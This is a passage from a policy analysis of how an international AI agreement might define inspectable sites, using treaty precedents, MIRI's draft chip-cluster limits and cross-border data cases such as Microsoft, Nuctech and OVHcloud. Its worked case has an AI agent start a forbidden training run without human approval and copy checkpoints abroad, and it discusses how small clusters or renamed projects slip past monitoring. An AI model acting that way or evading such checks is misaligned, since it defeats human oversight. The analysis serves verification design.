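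The state asking for the inspection specifies a requested perimeter, using coordinates or a map. If the inspected state objects, it has 24 hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country to propose an alternative perimeter. The alternative must contain the whole requested area and should stay close to it. The inspection team and the inspected state then negotiate a final perimeter. If they have not agreed within 72 hours of the team reaching the alternative perimeter, the alternative becomes final.

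The negotiators therefore can't shrink the area to leave out a suspicious building. They can only move the outer line, for instance to follow an existing fence. The inspected state also can't win by refusing to agree, because the procedure has a default outcome.

In a challenge inspection, the inspected state has 12 hours from the inspectors' arrival to start recording all vehicles leaving the site, and the inspectors can then monitor the exits themselves. The state must let them inside the requested perimeter, under managed access, within 108 hours of their arrival. No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well this would work with an uncooperative government.

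For computing, the default outcome and the exit monitoring both look useful. A requested perimeter could be a list of accounts or machines instead of an outline on a map, and the inspected side could answer with a wider list, such as every account belonging to the same customer. Exit monitoring would mean recording outgoing data traffic and stopping anyone from deleting logs, files or keys. It would have to begin when the provider receives the request, because a twelve-hour delay that is reasonable for evidence moved by truck is much too long for data sent over a network.

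The convention also has a procedure for following evidence across a border. Part XI allows inspectors to extend the inspection site when they investigate an alleged use of chemical weapons. If the investigation needs to continue in a neighbouring member state, the head of the OPCW can ask that state for access. This is one of the few treaty procedures for extending an inspection beyond the state where it started. It still depends on the neighbour's agreement, and it was written for physical traces.

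### Missile bases on agreed diagrams

The United States and the Soviet Union already knew roughly where each other's strategic missile bases were. They needed to count large objects without showing the other side's officers everything else. Under the 1991 START treaty, they did this by exchanging site diagrams in advance. For an entire base of land-based missiles, the *START Treaty* required a simplified diagram showing each silo, plus the reference point and approximate boundary of each restricted area and maintenance facility.

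START also had to handle missile launchers that drive on roads. It required them to stay in restricted areas of no more than five square kilometres each, except during exercises, maintenance and similar absences. The treaty changed how the two militaries could base their missiles so that inspectors would know where to look. An AI agreement could similarly require covered research to run only in named cloud regions, instead of trying to describe wherever it happens to run.

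At a base, inspectors confirmed the number and type of declared items and that no others were present, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects*. They could look inside a container, vehicle or building only if it was large enough to hold one of the items they were counting. This protected a lot of unrelated military equipment without weakening the inspection much, since a missile would not fit in a smaller space.

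The parties could redraw a site's diagram, but doing so took some diplomacy. In May 1996 the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which oversaw the treaty, met in Geneva and issued *Joint Statement Number S-1* (1996) to change the boundary of a base for road-mobile missiles at Teykovo, Russia. Its first item was a new outline for the base's maintenance facility.

New START, the successor treaty, kept the site diagrams. It took effect in 2011. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), the two countries extended it in 2021 by five years, to February 2026. Both sides exchanged data on their forces, updated it every six months, and checked it through inspections. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) puts the limit at 18 inspections a year. Ten of these were short-notice visits to bases with deployed missiles, bombers or submarines,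 where inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads.

The diagrams cover only declared sites. START I partly addressed undeclared sites through suspect-site inspections, one of the 12 inspection types listed in a US analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists. New START had only two types of inspection, both for declared facilities.

An agreed diagram would suit data centers fairly well. It could show the halls that a covered project uses, the number of chips in each and the connections between them, so inspectors and operators wouldn't have to argue about them on arrival. It could also show off-site parts of the project, such as the control plane and the places where checkpoints go. But a developer can move work to another region with one command, so an agreement could not require the parties to meet over every change. It would need a standing list that the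 provider updates automatically.

New START gave an inspected site a boundary in time as well as on the ground, which may matter more than the diagram. After one side announced an inspection, the other had to observe "pre-inspection restrictions", which limited movements at the base. The treaty's inspection annex, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, based some of the inspectors' checks on the missiles that were at the site when these restrictions took effect. For computing, the site could include whatever an account held at the moment of notice, even if the customer deleted or moved it before inspectors arrived.

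### Military units instead of fences

The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty, signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. These belong to units, and a single base may house several units, sometimes from more than one country. The *Protocol on Inspection*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, therefore distinguishes an inspection site from an "object of verification". The site is the area, location or facility where an inspection takes place. The object of verification is what the inspectors come to check, normally a brigade, regiment, air wing, independent battalion or similar unit.

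Under the protocol text on the Dutch government's law site, Overheid.nl (1993), inspecting one object at a site uses up one inspection from the annual quota. A state that put five regiments behind one fence would still have five objects open to inspection. How many inspections a state must accept depends on its own objects and on those of foreign forces stationed on its territory. When inspectors visit an object belonging to foreign forces, the escorts normally come from both countries.

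The unit can also be too narrow. An inspector visiting one regiment has no general right to search its neighbour's equipment, and a force that nobody has declared is not on the list. The treaty deals with this through challenge inspections in a "specified area", which can be anywhere on a state's territory within the treaty's zone, apart from sites covered by the other inspection procedures. Each state with territory in the zone must accept at least one of these inspections a year.

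This definition comes closest to what an AI agreement needs. A research project has a purpose, a chain of command, staff, accounts and agents, much as a regiment has officers and tanks. If the project were the object of verification, inspectors could start with it and then find out which places it uses. In the worked case, they would have grounds to inspect both the offices in State A and the chips in State C.

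But a regiment has a notified strength and a home base, and is hard to disband and rebuild under a new name unnoticed. A developer can split a project in two, rename it or give half of it to a subsidiary in an afternoon. Inspectors of a CFE unit also usually go to one place, while inspectors of an AI project may have to visit several. The treaty's text therefore supports the idea of inspecting a unit, but is no evidence that inspectors could track one that changes this easily.

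### Applying the four rules to the worked case

The table shows what each treaty's rule would cover if an agreement copied it with few changes. The facility in the nuclear rule would be the data center in State C, and the unit in the CFE rule would be the research project.

| Rule | Developer's offices in State A | Chips in State C | Provider's control plane, outside State C | Checkpoint copies in State D |
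|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear site (IAEA) | Outside | Inside | Outside, unless nearness no longer matters | Outside |
| Chemical plant site | Outside | Inside, with the building's operator responsible | Outside | Outside |
| Missile base diagram (START) | Inside if the parties draw it in | Inside if the parties draw it in | Inside if the parties draw it in | Outside, because D has not joined |
| Military unit (CFE) | Inside | Inside | Inside only if the unit includes the provider's systems | Part of the unit, but D owes no access |

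The nuclear and chemical rules both cover only the data center in State C. The other two can cover more, but only if a site no longer has to be one piece of ground. None of them covers the copies in State D.

### Missiles stay put and checkpoints do not

The comparison with arms control works best for chips, because nobody can duplicate a rack of processors, a missile or a kilogram of plutonium by sending a file. If a data center has fewer chips than its operator declared, the missing ones must be somewhere. IAEA accounting relies on the same principle for nuclear material. Inspectors divide a country's nuclear facilities into areas, record what enters and leaves each one, and compare the books with a physical count. The IAEA calls any difference "material unaccounted for".

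This method does not work for checkpoints because copying one leaves the original in place. After the system in the worked case sends a checkpoint to State D, a perfect inventory of the storage in State C would show nothing missing, so inspectors could not use it to rule out copies elsewhere.

The speed of copying is the other problem. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a state that plans to ship more than a small amount of nuclear material abroad must normally tell the agency at least two weeks before packing it, so that inspectors can measure and seal it. The invented developer copies a checkpoint to State D every six hours, or 56 times in two weeks. Announcing each copy would be pointless, but a standing declaration that copies go to a particular storage site would be easy to make.

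Short-notice visits are much less effective at data centers for the same reason. The two-hour rule works at a nuclear site because it is hard to empty a hot cell in two hours. An ordinary data center connection of ten gigabits a second can carry nine terabytes in that time, more than four copies of the trillion-parameter model described earlier, and the operator can then delete the originals in seconds.

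Moving nuclear material also tends to leave traces. The Additional Protocol allows inspectors to take swabs and samples of soil and water, and by June 1997 the IAEA had collected reference samples at eight enrichment plants and 39 hot cells to compare with later ones. A wiped storage system may leave nothing for an inspector to collect at the site. The evidence that it once held a checkpoint would be in the logs of the provider, the developer or a network operator, and those logs may be in a different country from the drives.

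## Four ways to define the site for AI research

An agreement on AI research could define the inspectable site as a building, a cluster of chips, a company or a research project. Inspectors can visit a building or a cluster directly, but a company or a project consists of people, accounts and files, so inspectors first have to work out where it is.

The worked case can be used to test all four definitions. Suppose that one night an agent on the developer's account starts a training run in State C without human approval, which the agreement forbids. Suppose also that the developer rents 4,000 of the 20,000 chips in the State C building, and other tenants rent the rest.

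| Site | Who declares it | What inspectors may enter or open | What it misses in the worked case | Innocent activity it takes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | State C, using the operator's figures | The data hall and its equipment | Who started each job and why, and every file stored elsewhere | All the other tenants' work |
| Chip cluster | State C, for every cluster above a size limit | The chips, their connections and evidence of how they are used | Small jobs, most of what agents do, and stored files | Other tenants, universities and scientific computing |
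| Company | Developer, through State A | Offices, staff, code, logs and accounts | The racks, the provider's records and any account the company hides | Unrelated products and customers' data |
| Research project | Developer, through State A, with the provider confirming | The project's jobs and files, and the machines that ran them | Projects that nobody declared | Shared code and partners' files |

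### The building

Under a building rule, State C would declare the data center's address, its operator and the number of chips inside, and inspectors could enter the whole building. The definition is simple to apply because nobody can dispute where the building is and one state can grant access.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey of the options, describes ten ways to check compliance. It treats inspections of data centers and inspections of AI developers as separate methods. Data center inspectors would assess the facility's size and check that it follows any rules on hardware and security. To detect a forbidden training run, inspectors would probably also need chips that log their own activity.

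In the test, the inspectors would find 20,000 chips, most of them busy. They could not tell that one job lacked a human's approval, because the approval records are in the developer's files.

The inspectors would also collect a lot of information about people who have nothing to do with the case, because cameras and power meters that cover the building record the other tenants' 16,000 chips. Separating AI chips from ordinary servers would limit this, since a hospital's patient records and a bank's payment system would then be in a different building. Under MIRI's draft agreement, states would aim for this separation, but according to its notes it may be more trouble than it is worth, because the two often share a building today. It also would not protect a tenant with its own AI work in the same hall.

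### MIRI's covered chip cluster

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote for MIRI, gives the most detailed definition of a cluster. Their draft agreement would stop AI development from advancing toward systems much smarter than humans, and it shares several provisions with the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It site. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the inspections.

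States would have to declare every covered chip cluster on their territory. A cluster is covered if its chips have more computing capacity than 16 H100s and meet at least one of three conditions: they are in the same place, the connections between the machines that house them total more than 25 gigabits a second, or someone has "networked [them] to perform workloads together". Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would count, and so would every supercomputer. The bandwidth threshold is meant to exclude private individuals, since almost no home internet connection is that fast.

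The limit of 16 comes from the draft's limits on training, which it measures in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. A training run above 10²² FLOP needs approval, and one above 10²⁴ is banned. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴. An H100 chip can do just under 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, so 16 of them can do about 3.2 × 10¹⁶. Scher and colleagues assume that a real training run achieves half of that, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, 10²² FLOP takes about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long, or two years.

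A group just within the limit would therefore need about a week for a run that should have had approval, but two years for a banned one. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of unapproved runs because models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless. They call their numbers best guesses and say the limit might have to fall to 8 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory is roughly that size, so some academic groups would be close to the limit.

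If the developer's 4,000 chips in State C are H100s, they could reach 10²² FLOP in 42 minutes and 10²⁴ in just under three days. State C would have to register them within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, listing their location, type, number, serial numbers and connections, and update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors could then monitor the chips continuously, using cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. They could also ask the operator to declare what the chips are doing, and rerun a declared job to see whether it gives the same result.

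In the test, much depends on the size of the agent's run. If the agent used all 4,000 chips for eight hours, it performed about 10²³ FLOP, ten times the level that needs approval. The inspectors would have evidence of a run that size but no report of it, which is enough to start asking questions. If the agent used 64 chips for eight hours, it performed about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The draft would not require anyone to report that run, although the agreement in the worked case forbids it.

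The operator's declaration is weak when the machines are rented, because the provider in State C does not know what the job is for. For large runs, the draft partly solves this by requiring the state to submit the training code and data in advance. Inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing while physically present at the training facility. In the worked case, the inspectors would be in State C, and the people who could explain the code would be in State A.

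The definition also covers only chips. The storage site in State D has no chips, so the checkpoint copies there would be outside a covered cluster even if State D joined. For a run that needs approval, the technical body can ask for checkpoints, which would give it a copy of the model but not the locations of the other copies.

Other tenants' work is less exposed than under a building rule if the monitoring equipment collects little. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its papers for a technical workshop describes two designs. One is a program that recognises training from a chip's power and memory use, without reading the chip's data. The other is a device on every cable into and out of a facility. The device computes short fingerprints of all the data that passes, including any checkpoint sent to State D, and stores the fingerprints elsewhere. Inspectors never see the data, but they can ask the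 owner to send it again and check that the fingerprints match. Both designs are research proposals, and neither would identify who started a job.

### One cluster in two countries

The joint-work test has no distance limit and doesn't mention borders. Suppose the developer also rents chips in State E, another member of the agreement, and trains one model across both regions. On a plain reading, the chips in C and E form one covered cluster, as Microsoft's linked data centers in Atlanta and Wisconsin would.

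The answer is less clear if the developer runs separate agents in each region and the agents only exchange text messages, because the draft does not define "workload". If a whole research project counts as one workload, every region it uses belongs to one cluster, but if each agent's task is its own workload, the regions are separate.

Read literally, the bandwidth test could merge a provider's entire worldwide fleet into one cluster, including machines used by unrelated customers, because large providers connect their regions with fiber that carries far more than 25 gigabits a second. Scher and colleagues probably did not intend this, since they chose the figure to separate data centers from home connections.

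None of this affects what states must declare for big data halls, because each half is over the limit anyway, though it matters for small ones. Ten H100s in State C and ten in State E make a cluster of 20 when they work together, but each state has to declare the clusters within its own jurisdiction, and neither has more than the limit of 16 chips. The draft does not specify which state should list the cluster.

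Calling the two halves one site would not get inspectors into both either. For a challenge inspection, the draft requires "the nation in which the site is present" to grant access within 24 hours. This assumes there is only one such nation, but here inspectors would need permission from two. An agreement could count linked chips together when measuring their size, and make each state responsible for admitting inspectors to its own part. The register would help because State C has to list its chips' connections, so inspectors could see a link to State E and know to request access there next.

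This works only if somebody can say what belongs to the cluster. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between distributed and decentralised training, which policy discussions often confuse. Distributed training runs on several clusters, as it would for the developer with chips in C and E. In decentralised training, members of a community contribute their own machines. The developer can list its clusters, and an agreement can punish it for leaving one out. A loose group of volunteers may have no one who can list all their machines, and declaring those machines a single site would have little effect.

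### The memory limit of April 2026

The joint-work test was also supposed to stop projects from training a model on many small groups of chips, each under the limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the rule would have been hard to enforce. Inspectors who found one small group would have no proof that it was part of a larger project, and its owner could deny it.

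The proposal adds a second limit, on memory. It would cover any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to AI chips, which is what 16 H100s have. The two limits differ because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Nvidia's older A100 is available with the same 80 gigabytes as an H100 but runs at about a third of the speed. A cluster of 50 such A100s would be within the computing limit, but only 16 would fit within the memory limit.

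MIRI tested the change with a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger training runs that nobody has tried. In the simulation, the memory limit nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered machines and increased the number of sites needed fivefold, to tens of thousands. Technicians would visit every site and might report the project.

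MIRI says the change closes the loophole, but its own research is more cautious. According to MIRI's summary of his workshop paper on distributed training, Robi Rahman found that a project could pass 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest threshold in any current regulation, with under $4 billion of hardware in clusters too small to require monitoring. Rahman considers this cost unappealing but not prohibitive, and concludes that a limit on hardware would need support from chip tracking and whistleblower programs. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI writes that a memory limit might be sufficient. If it is not, governments could monitor smaller clusters, but they would have to track more places and be more intrusive. They could also ask internet companies to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent group might disguise it.

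Small clusters are also too numerous for any system built on visits. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and the United States and China must both agree to each one. That would cover a tiny fraction of tens of thousands of sites. Inspectors would have to follow the project, using evidence from one site to find the others.

### Why the cluster suits training better than agents

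All three tests in the cluster definition check whether chips can work together, because training requires it. Research agents mostly do inference, which needs much less communication between chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one "is not performing dangerous inference tasks". Their example of such a task is research that advances the creation of superintelligence.

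Scher and colleagues set this problem aside partly because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that inference with existing models could speed up research much. Anthropic's own measurements for August 2026 suggest that this judgement is already out of date. Scher and colleagues also write that if a model can substantially automate AI development, an agreement has to control inference as well as training, and that this would require more invasive measures than their draft contains.

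The draft lets the technical body restrict the connections between chips so that a hall can run models but cannot train large ones. This is a sensible way to stop large training runs, but it would hinder inspectors looking for research by AI agents. Several hundred agents could still read papers, write code and plan experiments in the restricted hall, and inspectors would see the pattern of use that the restriction permits.

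Agents can also do useful work below the size limit. Sixteen chips could supply the computing for Anthropic's nine-agent experiment in under 19 days, and nobody would have to declare them. This estimate is rough because part of the experiment's $18,000 cost may have gone to something other than renting chips. The experiment was also narrow, and it is only one example.

Approvals would also be a burden. If agents on the developer's 4,000 chips did nothing but train models, they could finish about 34 runs of 10²² FLOP every day. Inspectors from two countries would have to approve each run over that size, and the agents could avoid approval by keeping each run slightly smaller. Inspectors would do better to examine the program that decides which experiments to run, but that program runs on ordinary servers, which the cluster definition does not cover.

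Successful agents would also make the size limit obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. To stay as protective, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and to fewer than two after the second. Automated research would presumably require the limit to fall faster. This is the draft's main reason for restricting research as well as chips, but inspecting a cluster is a poor way to check whether people are following a restriction on research.

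### Tracking chips or tracking data centers

Inspectors need a list of places to visit. One approach is to list data centers, and another is to list chips and record where each one is. MIRI's draft takes the second approach and cites the earlier report by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, in support.

Large data centers are easy to list because their power lines, cooling equipment and heat are visible from satellites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find any site with more than about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. Wasil and colleagues note that someone could still hide a large data center underground or inside a power plant, where its electricity use would not stand out.

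Chips are small, but they come from very few companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, so sales records can show who bought them. Each chip also has a serial number that stays the same when its owner moves it, so inspectors would notice if a registered chip went missing. If they relied on a list of buildings, they would not notice one that had been left off, because they would have no record of it.

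The chip list would start with large gaps. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Tracking only newly made chips would miss these. They argue that the danger depends on the total number of unmonitored chips, even if those become a small share of the world's supply, so their draft has police, customs officers and intelligence agencies search for existing chips.

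An agreement also has to decide which chips belong on the list. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce agreements through hardware, covers chines made for AI and leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. That scope is reasonable for training, but for research agents it leaves out the machines that hold the agent's instructions and transcripts. The survey assesses only technical feasibility, not objections based on sovereignty or commercial secrecy, which would be serious for hardware that a foreign company owns.

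The case for tracking chips seems stronger when inspectors are looking for hidden capacity. It is weaker for rented machines, because the serial numbers in State C identify the chips as the provider's property and do not change when one tenant replaces another within an hour. Inspectors who want to know who is using a chip also need the provider's list of tenants.

### The company and everything it controls

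The company definition starts with the organisation that decides what research to do. The developer would declare its offices, subsidiaries, cloud accounts, storage and encryption keys, and State A would vouch for the list. Inspectors could then carry out what Wasil and colleagues call AI developer inspections, which include interviewing staff, auditing documents and training records, and possibly reviewing code.

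MIRI's draft applies a version of this to its research ban. The United States and China could place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations and interview researchers who have worked on restricted subjects. The researcher's home state could watch the interview. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough for such a program.

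This definition depends on what "controls" means. If it means majority ownership, the site would include a subsidiary but not a rented machine, which belongs to the provider. A broader test would include any system where the company can start jobs or open files, whether rented or not. The site would then include the developer's accounts in State C and its checkpoint copies in State D, but not the buildings that house them. This is an advantage over defining the site as a building or cluster, because staff in State A can open the copies without anyone travelling to State D. State D's law might still prevent this.

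In the test, inspectors at the developer's office could check its agent platform's records and see a training run with no sign-off, unless the agent had used an account that the developer never declared. Under the definition, failing to declare the account would be a breach, which a billing record that surfaced later could prove. But inspectors would have no right to ask the provider for its billing records, because the developer does not control it.

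The definition also misses outsiders who work with the company, such as contractors, university partners and former employees who have started a new firm. A secret state project may have no company to inspect.

A rule that opened everything a company controls would expose little unrelated activity at a developer with 200 researchers and one product. Google, however, develops frontier models, runs an email service and rents machines to other developers, including Anthropic, so the same rule would expose millions of private messages and a competitor's accounts. Anthropic runs research and customer services on one shared pool of computers, so inspectors there would encounter customers' conversations. An agreement could limit the site to the teams and systems that build or run covered models, but the company would probably have to draw that line itself. The agreement would then need to require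 the company to explain any odd exclusions, as the IAEA recommends for states that draw the boundary of a nuclear site.

### The research project, wherever its jobs and files go

Defining the site as a project borrows from the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, under which inspectors check a regiment instead of a base. The developer would register each project before work began, listing its purpose, the people responsible, the accounts and credentials its agents use, the cloud regions where they may start jobs, and the places where its files go. The provider would confirm the accounts and regions from its own records.

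This definition makes the largest difference in the test. The site now includes both the provider's record of the job and the developer's record of approvals, so inspectors can compare evidence from two companies that would have to collude to deceive them. It also limits what inspectors see of other tenants, because they have grounds to examine only the 4,000 chips that ran the project's jobs, although they may walk past the other 16,000.

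MIRI's draft contains a small version of this idea. Its advance report on a training run describes a piece of work, including the code, data and expected size. But the report covers only one run, and an automated project may consist of thousands of small runs and the weeks agents spend planning them.

This definition is hard to write because a project has no clear boundary. Suppose an agent in the worked case writes a faster training method and saves it in the company's shared code library, and next month another team uses it in a translation product. If inspectors may follow every file wherever it goes, the site now includes the translation team and will eventually include most of the company. One workable limit would include any system from which the project's people or agents start jobs, and any place that stores the project's checkpoints, code or results, but exclude people who only use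 a finished product. It would still cover some innocent material, such as a dataset that the project shares with a university.

Of more than 20 options for verifying research restrictions, MIRI's summary highlights automated reviews of research that pass a case to a person only when necessary, which could reduce how much human inspectors read. The options also include international search warrants, which would suit a project spread over several places, though each state would have to agree to honour them.

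The other weakness is registration, because a developer can run forbidden work under the name of a permitted project or not register it at all. As a check, an agreement could require every job on a covered cluster to carry the number of a registered project, using the labels that cloud providers already let customers attach to their machines. Inspectors could immediately question any large job without a number. A job with the wrong number would be harder to spot, but they could compare its size and timing with what the project had declared. They would need the cluster definition to decide which machines must apply the rule, and the project definition to decide which records to open.

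A project that used only undeclared clusters of 16 chips or fewer would never have to attach a number to anything. The developer would have to declare the copies in State D, but inspectors could reach them only through the developer's office in State A, as under the company definition.

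## Reaching records abroad from a company's own offices

If the site is defined as a company or a project, inspectors could open the checkpoint copies in State D from the developer's office in State A. That office is an access point, a place from which people can open records stored elsewhere. Police and competition authorities already work this way when they order a company within their jurisdiction to retrieve data, rather than sending officers to the building that holds it.

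Police cannot normally search premises abroad, but a court can issue a production order requiring a person or company to hand over records they control. privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), by a Canadian lawyer who helps companies respond to police demands, explains that such an order generally works wherever the records are, as long as the court has jurisdiction over the recipient. Most disputes are about how closely the company must be connected to the records and to the state issuing the order.

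### Microsoft, Google and the CLOUD Act

In December 2013 a US judge in New York approved a warrant for a Microsoft customer's email account in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were in a data center in Dublin. Microsoft chose each customer's data center based on the country the customer gave when signing up, which it did not verify. Its staff could retrieve the emails from offices in the United States.

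Two judges ruled for the government, reasoning that the warrant worked like a subpoena, which requires a company to produce documents it controls wherever they are. In July 2016 a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, reversed them. It found no sign that Congress had meant the 1986 law behind the warrant, the Stored Communications Act, to apply abroad. The court held that the law mainly protected users' privacy, and that the invasion of privacy would take place in Dublin, where Microsoft would collect the emails. Under that ruling, prosecutors would have had to ask Ireland for help getting them.

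In February 2017, Thomas Rueter, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, came to the opposite conclusion about Google. Google's network automatically moved some data between data centers for speed and reliability, and could split one file across several countries. The data might be in a different country by the time Google received the warrant, so Google produced only what it could confirm was in the United States.

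Rueter ordered Google to produce the rest. He reasoned that copying a file from a foreign server to California does not interfere with the owner's use of it, so nothing is seized abroad, and that the invasion of privacy happens when investigators read the copy in Pennsylvania. He also thought asking foreign governments for help would be impractical, because nobody could tell which government to ask and only Google's American staff could retrieve the content. A district judge upheld the ruling that August.

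An AI developer whose scheduler sends jobs to whichever cloud has free chips is in a similar position to Google. If inspectors had to find out where each log was before asking for it, they would often send their requests to the wrong country.

Congress settled the question for the United States in March 2018, before the Supreme Court decided the Microsoft case. The CLOUD Act requires providers of communications and cloud services to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot.

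The Act did not remove the need for a warrant, and it does not cover every company's internal files. For files outside the Act, prosecutors use subpoenas, which have long reached records abroad under a similar test of whether the company controls them. In the early 1980s American courts fined the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with a branch in Florida, $1.825 million for its delay in producing records from the Cayman Islands, where secrecy law protected them.

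The CLOUD Act also allows the United States to sign agreements that let each country's investigators send orders directly to the other's providers in serious criminal cases. The agreement with Britain took effect in 2022 and the one with Australia in 2024. Each government removes its own legal obstacles in advance, so the provider doesn't face conflicting laws.

Osler, a Canadian law firm, notes in *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* that other countries have similar powers under laws such as Britain's Crime (Overseas Production Orders) Act and the EU's e-Evidence Regulation. The EU regulation, adopted in 2023 with a start date of 18 August 2026, lets a court in one member state order a service provider in another to produce electronic evidence, regardless of where the data is stored. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. A separate preservation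 order stops it from deleting the data for 60 days while the authorities prepare their request.

These deadlines are a useful starting point for AI inspections, but only the preservation order would need to take effect immediately. The regulation would not help a treaty inspector, because it is for criminal proceedings and binds only providers that offer services in the EU.

### Nuctech and the mailboxes in China

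The EU's investigation of Nuctech is a better test, because the company's home state objects. Nuctech makes security scanners for airports and ports. The European Commission suspected that Chinese subsidies were distorting competition in Nuctech's favour and used the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which allows unannounced inspections of business premises. Between 23 and 26 April 2024, Commission officials visited Nuctech's subsidiaries in Poland and the Netherlands and asked for the contents of several employees' mailboxes.

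According to the EU General Court's *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), the subsidiaries told the Commission that the employees whose mail it wanted were Chinese citizens, and that the mail was on the parent company's servers in China. The Commission asked the subsidiaries not to delete anything (a legal hold) and gave them until late May to produce the mail. They sued instead, and asked the court to suspend the inspection while it considered the case.

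They argued that the Commission could not extend its investigative powers to China and that complying would force the group to break Chinese law. They also argued that the regulation's wording covers only documents "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection".

The court's president refused the suspension on 12 August 2024. On jurisdiction, he applied a principle from competition law, under which EU rules apply to conduct anywhere if it has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. He reasoned that the Commission must therefore be able to request information from companies outside the EU, because companies could otherwise defeat an investigation by storing their data abroad.

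He noted that the subsidiaries had never explained why they could not open the mail, for example from laptops connected to the Chinese servers. They had said only that it was up to the parent company to reply.

The subsidiaries' argument from Chinese law also failed for lack of evidence. They cited several provisions, including one that punished unapproved disclosure of state secrets with up to seven years in prison. But they had not shown that the mailboxes contained state secrets, or that anyone had asked the Chinese authorities for permission. The president added that the group had chosen to do business in the EU, and that its freedom to store data wherever it liked did not allow it to withhold mail its employees used for their daily work in Europe.

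The title of law firm Skadden's 2024 summary, *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies*, overstates the ruling. The president decided only whether the arguments were strong and urgent enough to justify a suspension, and said he was not prejudging the main case. Nuctech appealed and lost in March 2025. Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for Foreign Subsidies* explains that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed the appeal on urgency alone, without deciding whether the Commission may demand the mail.

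The main case was heard in April 2026. According to Crofts (2026), in *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands*, Nuctech defended companies' freedom to structure their computer systems, and the judges asked whether the company could challenge follow-up demands for 21 mailboxes. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech*, written after the hearing, describes the case as still open.

According to the European Commission's *Summary notice concerning the initiation of an in-depth investigation in case FS.100068* (2026), the Commission meanwhile continued the inspection at its own offices in Brussels in mid-2024 and again in April 2025, then opened an in-depth investigation on 11 December 2025. It is unclear whether the Commission ever received the mailboxes. The Brussels sessions are a useful precedent because officials finished inspecting two companies, in Poland and the Netherlands,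 at a third location.

The Commission can fine an uncooperative company up to 1% of its annual turnover and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. It can also decide the case on the facts available, which may leave the company worse off than if it had cooperated. A treaty could borrow this last rule, since it works even if nobody retrieves the records. If a developer withheld the logs of a training run, inspectors could treat the run as unapproved.

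The final judgment could matter a good deal for AI, because the president's order supports the Commission on two grounds that lead to different rules. The first is that the European subsidiaries could probably open the mail themselves. If the court relies on this ground, a company can protect its records by cutting off its foreign offices' access. The second is that the whole group does business in the EU and so must answer for all its parts. If the court relies on this ground instead, cutting off access would not help the company.

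### OVHcloud and the limits of a local office

In one Canadian case, the company's local office probably cannot open the records. In April 2024, Canadian police obtained a production order against the French cloud provider OVHcloud and its Montreal subsidiary in a national security investigation. They wanted subscriber information and metadata, but not message content, for four IP addresses on servers in France, Britain and Australia.

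The subsidiary said it did not have the data. heise online's *Canadian Court*, which cites court documents, reports that the subsidiary has no technical access to its parent's systems. The parent said it did not operate in Canada and that French law forbade it to comply. It offered to preserve the data while Canada requested it under the two countries' mutual legal assistance treaty, which governs how each gathers evidence for the other.

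On 25 September 2025, Judge Heather Perkins-McVey of the Ontario Court of Justice upheld the order against both companies. According to privacylawyer.ca, she found that the subsidiary had enough control of the records because it could have them preserved and had helped police obtain similar records before. She also found that the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada through its data centers there and a website that presented the group as one global business.

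privacylawyer.ca criticises both findings. A parent company can usually make its subsidiary hand over records, as a Quebec court found in a 2025 case about TD Bank, but a subsidiary cannot give orders to its parent. The "virtual presence" test comes from a 2018 British Columbia case about Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, which had already promised to comply if it received an order. OVHcloud had refused. Canadian courts had also gone beyond local access before. In a case described in McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police*, Montreal police sought an order for Snapchat data in California that nobody could open from Canada.

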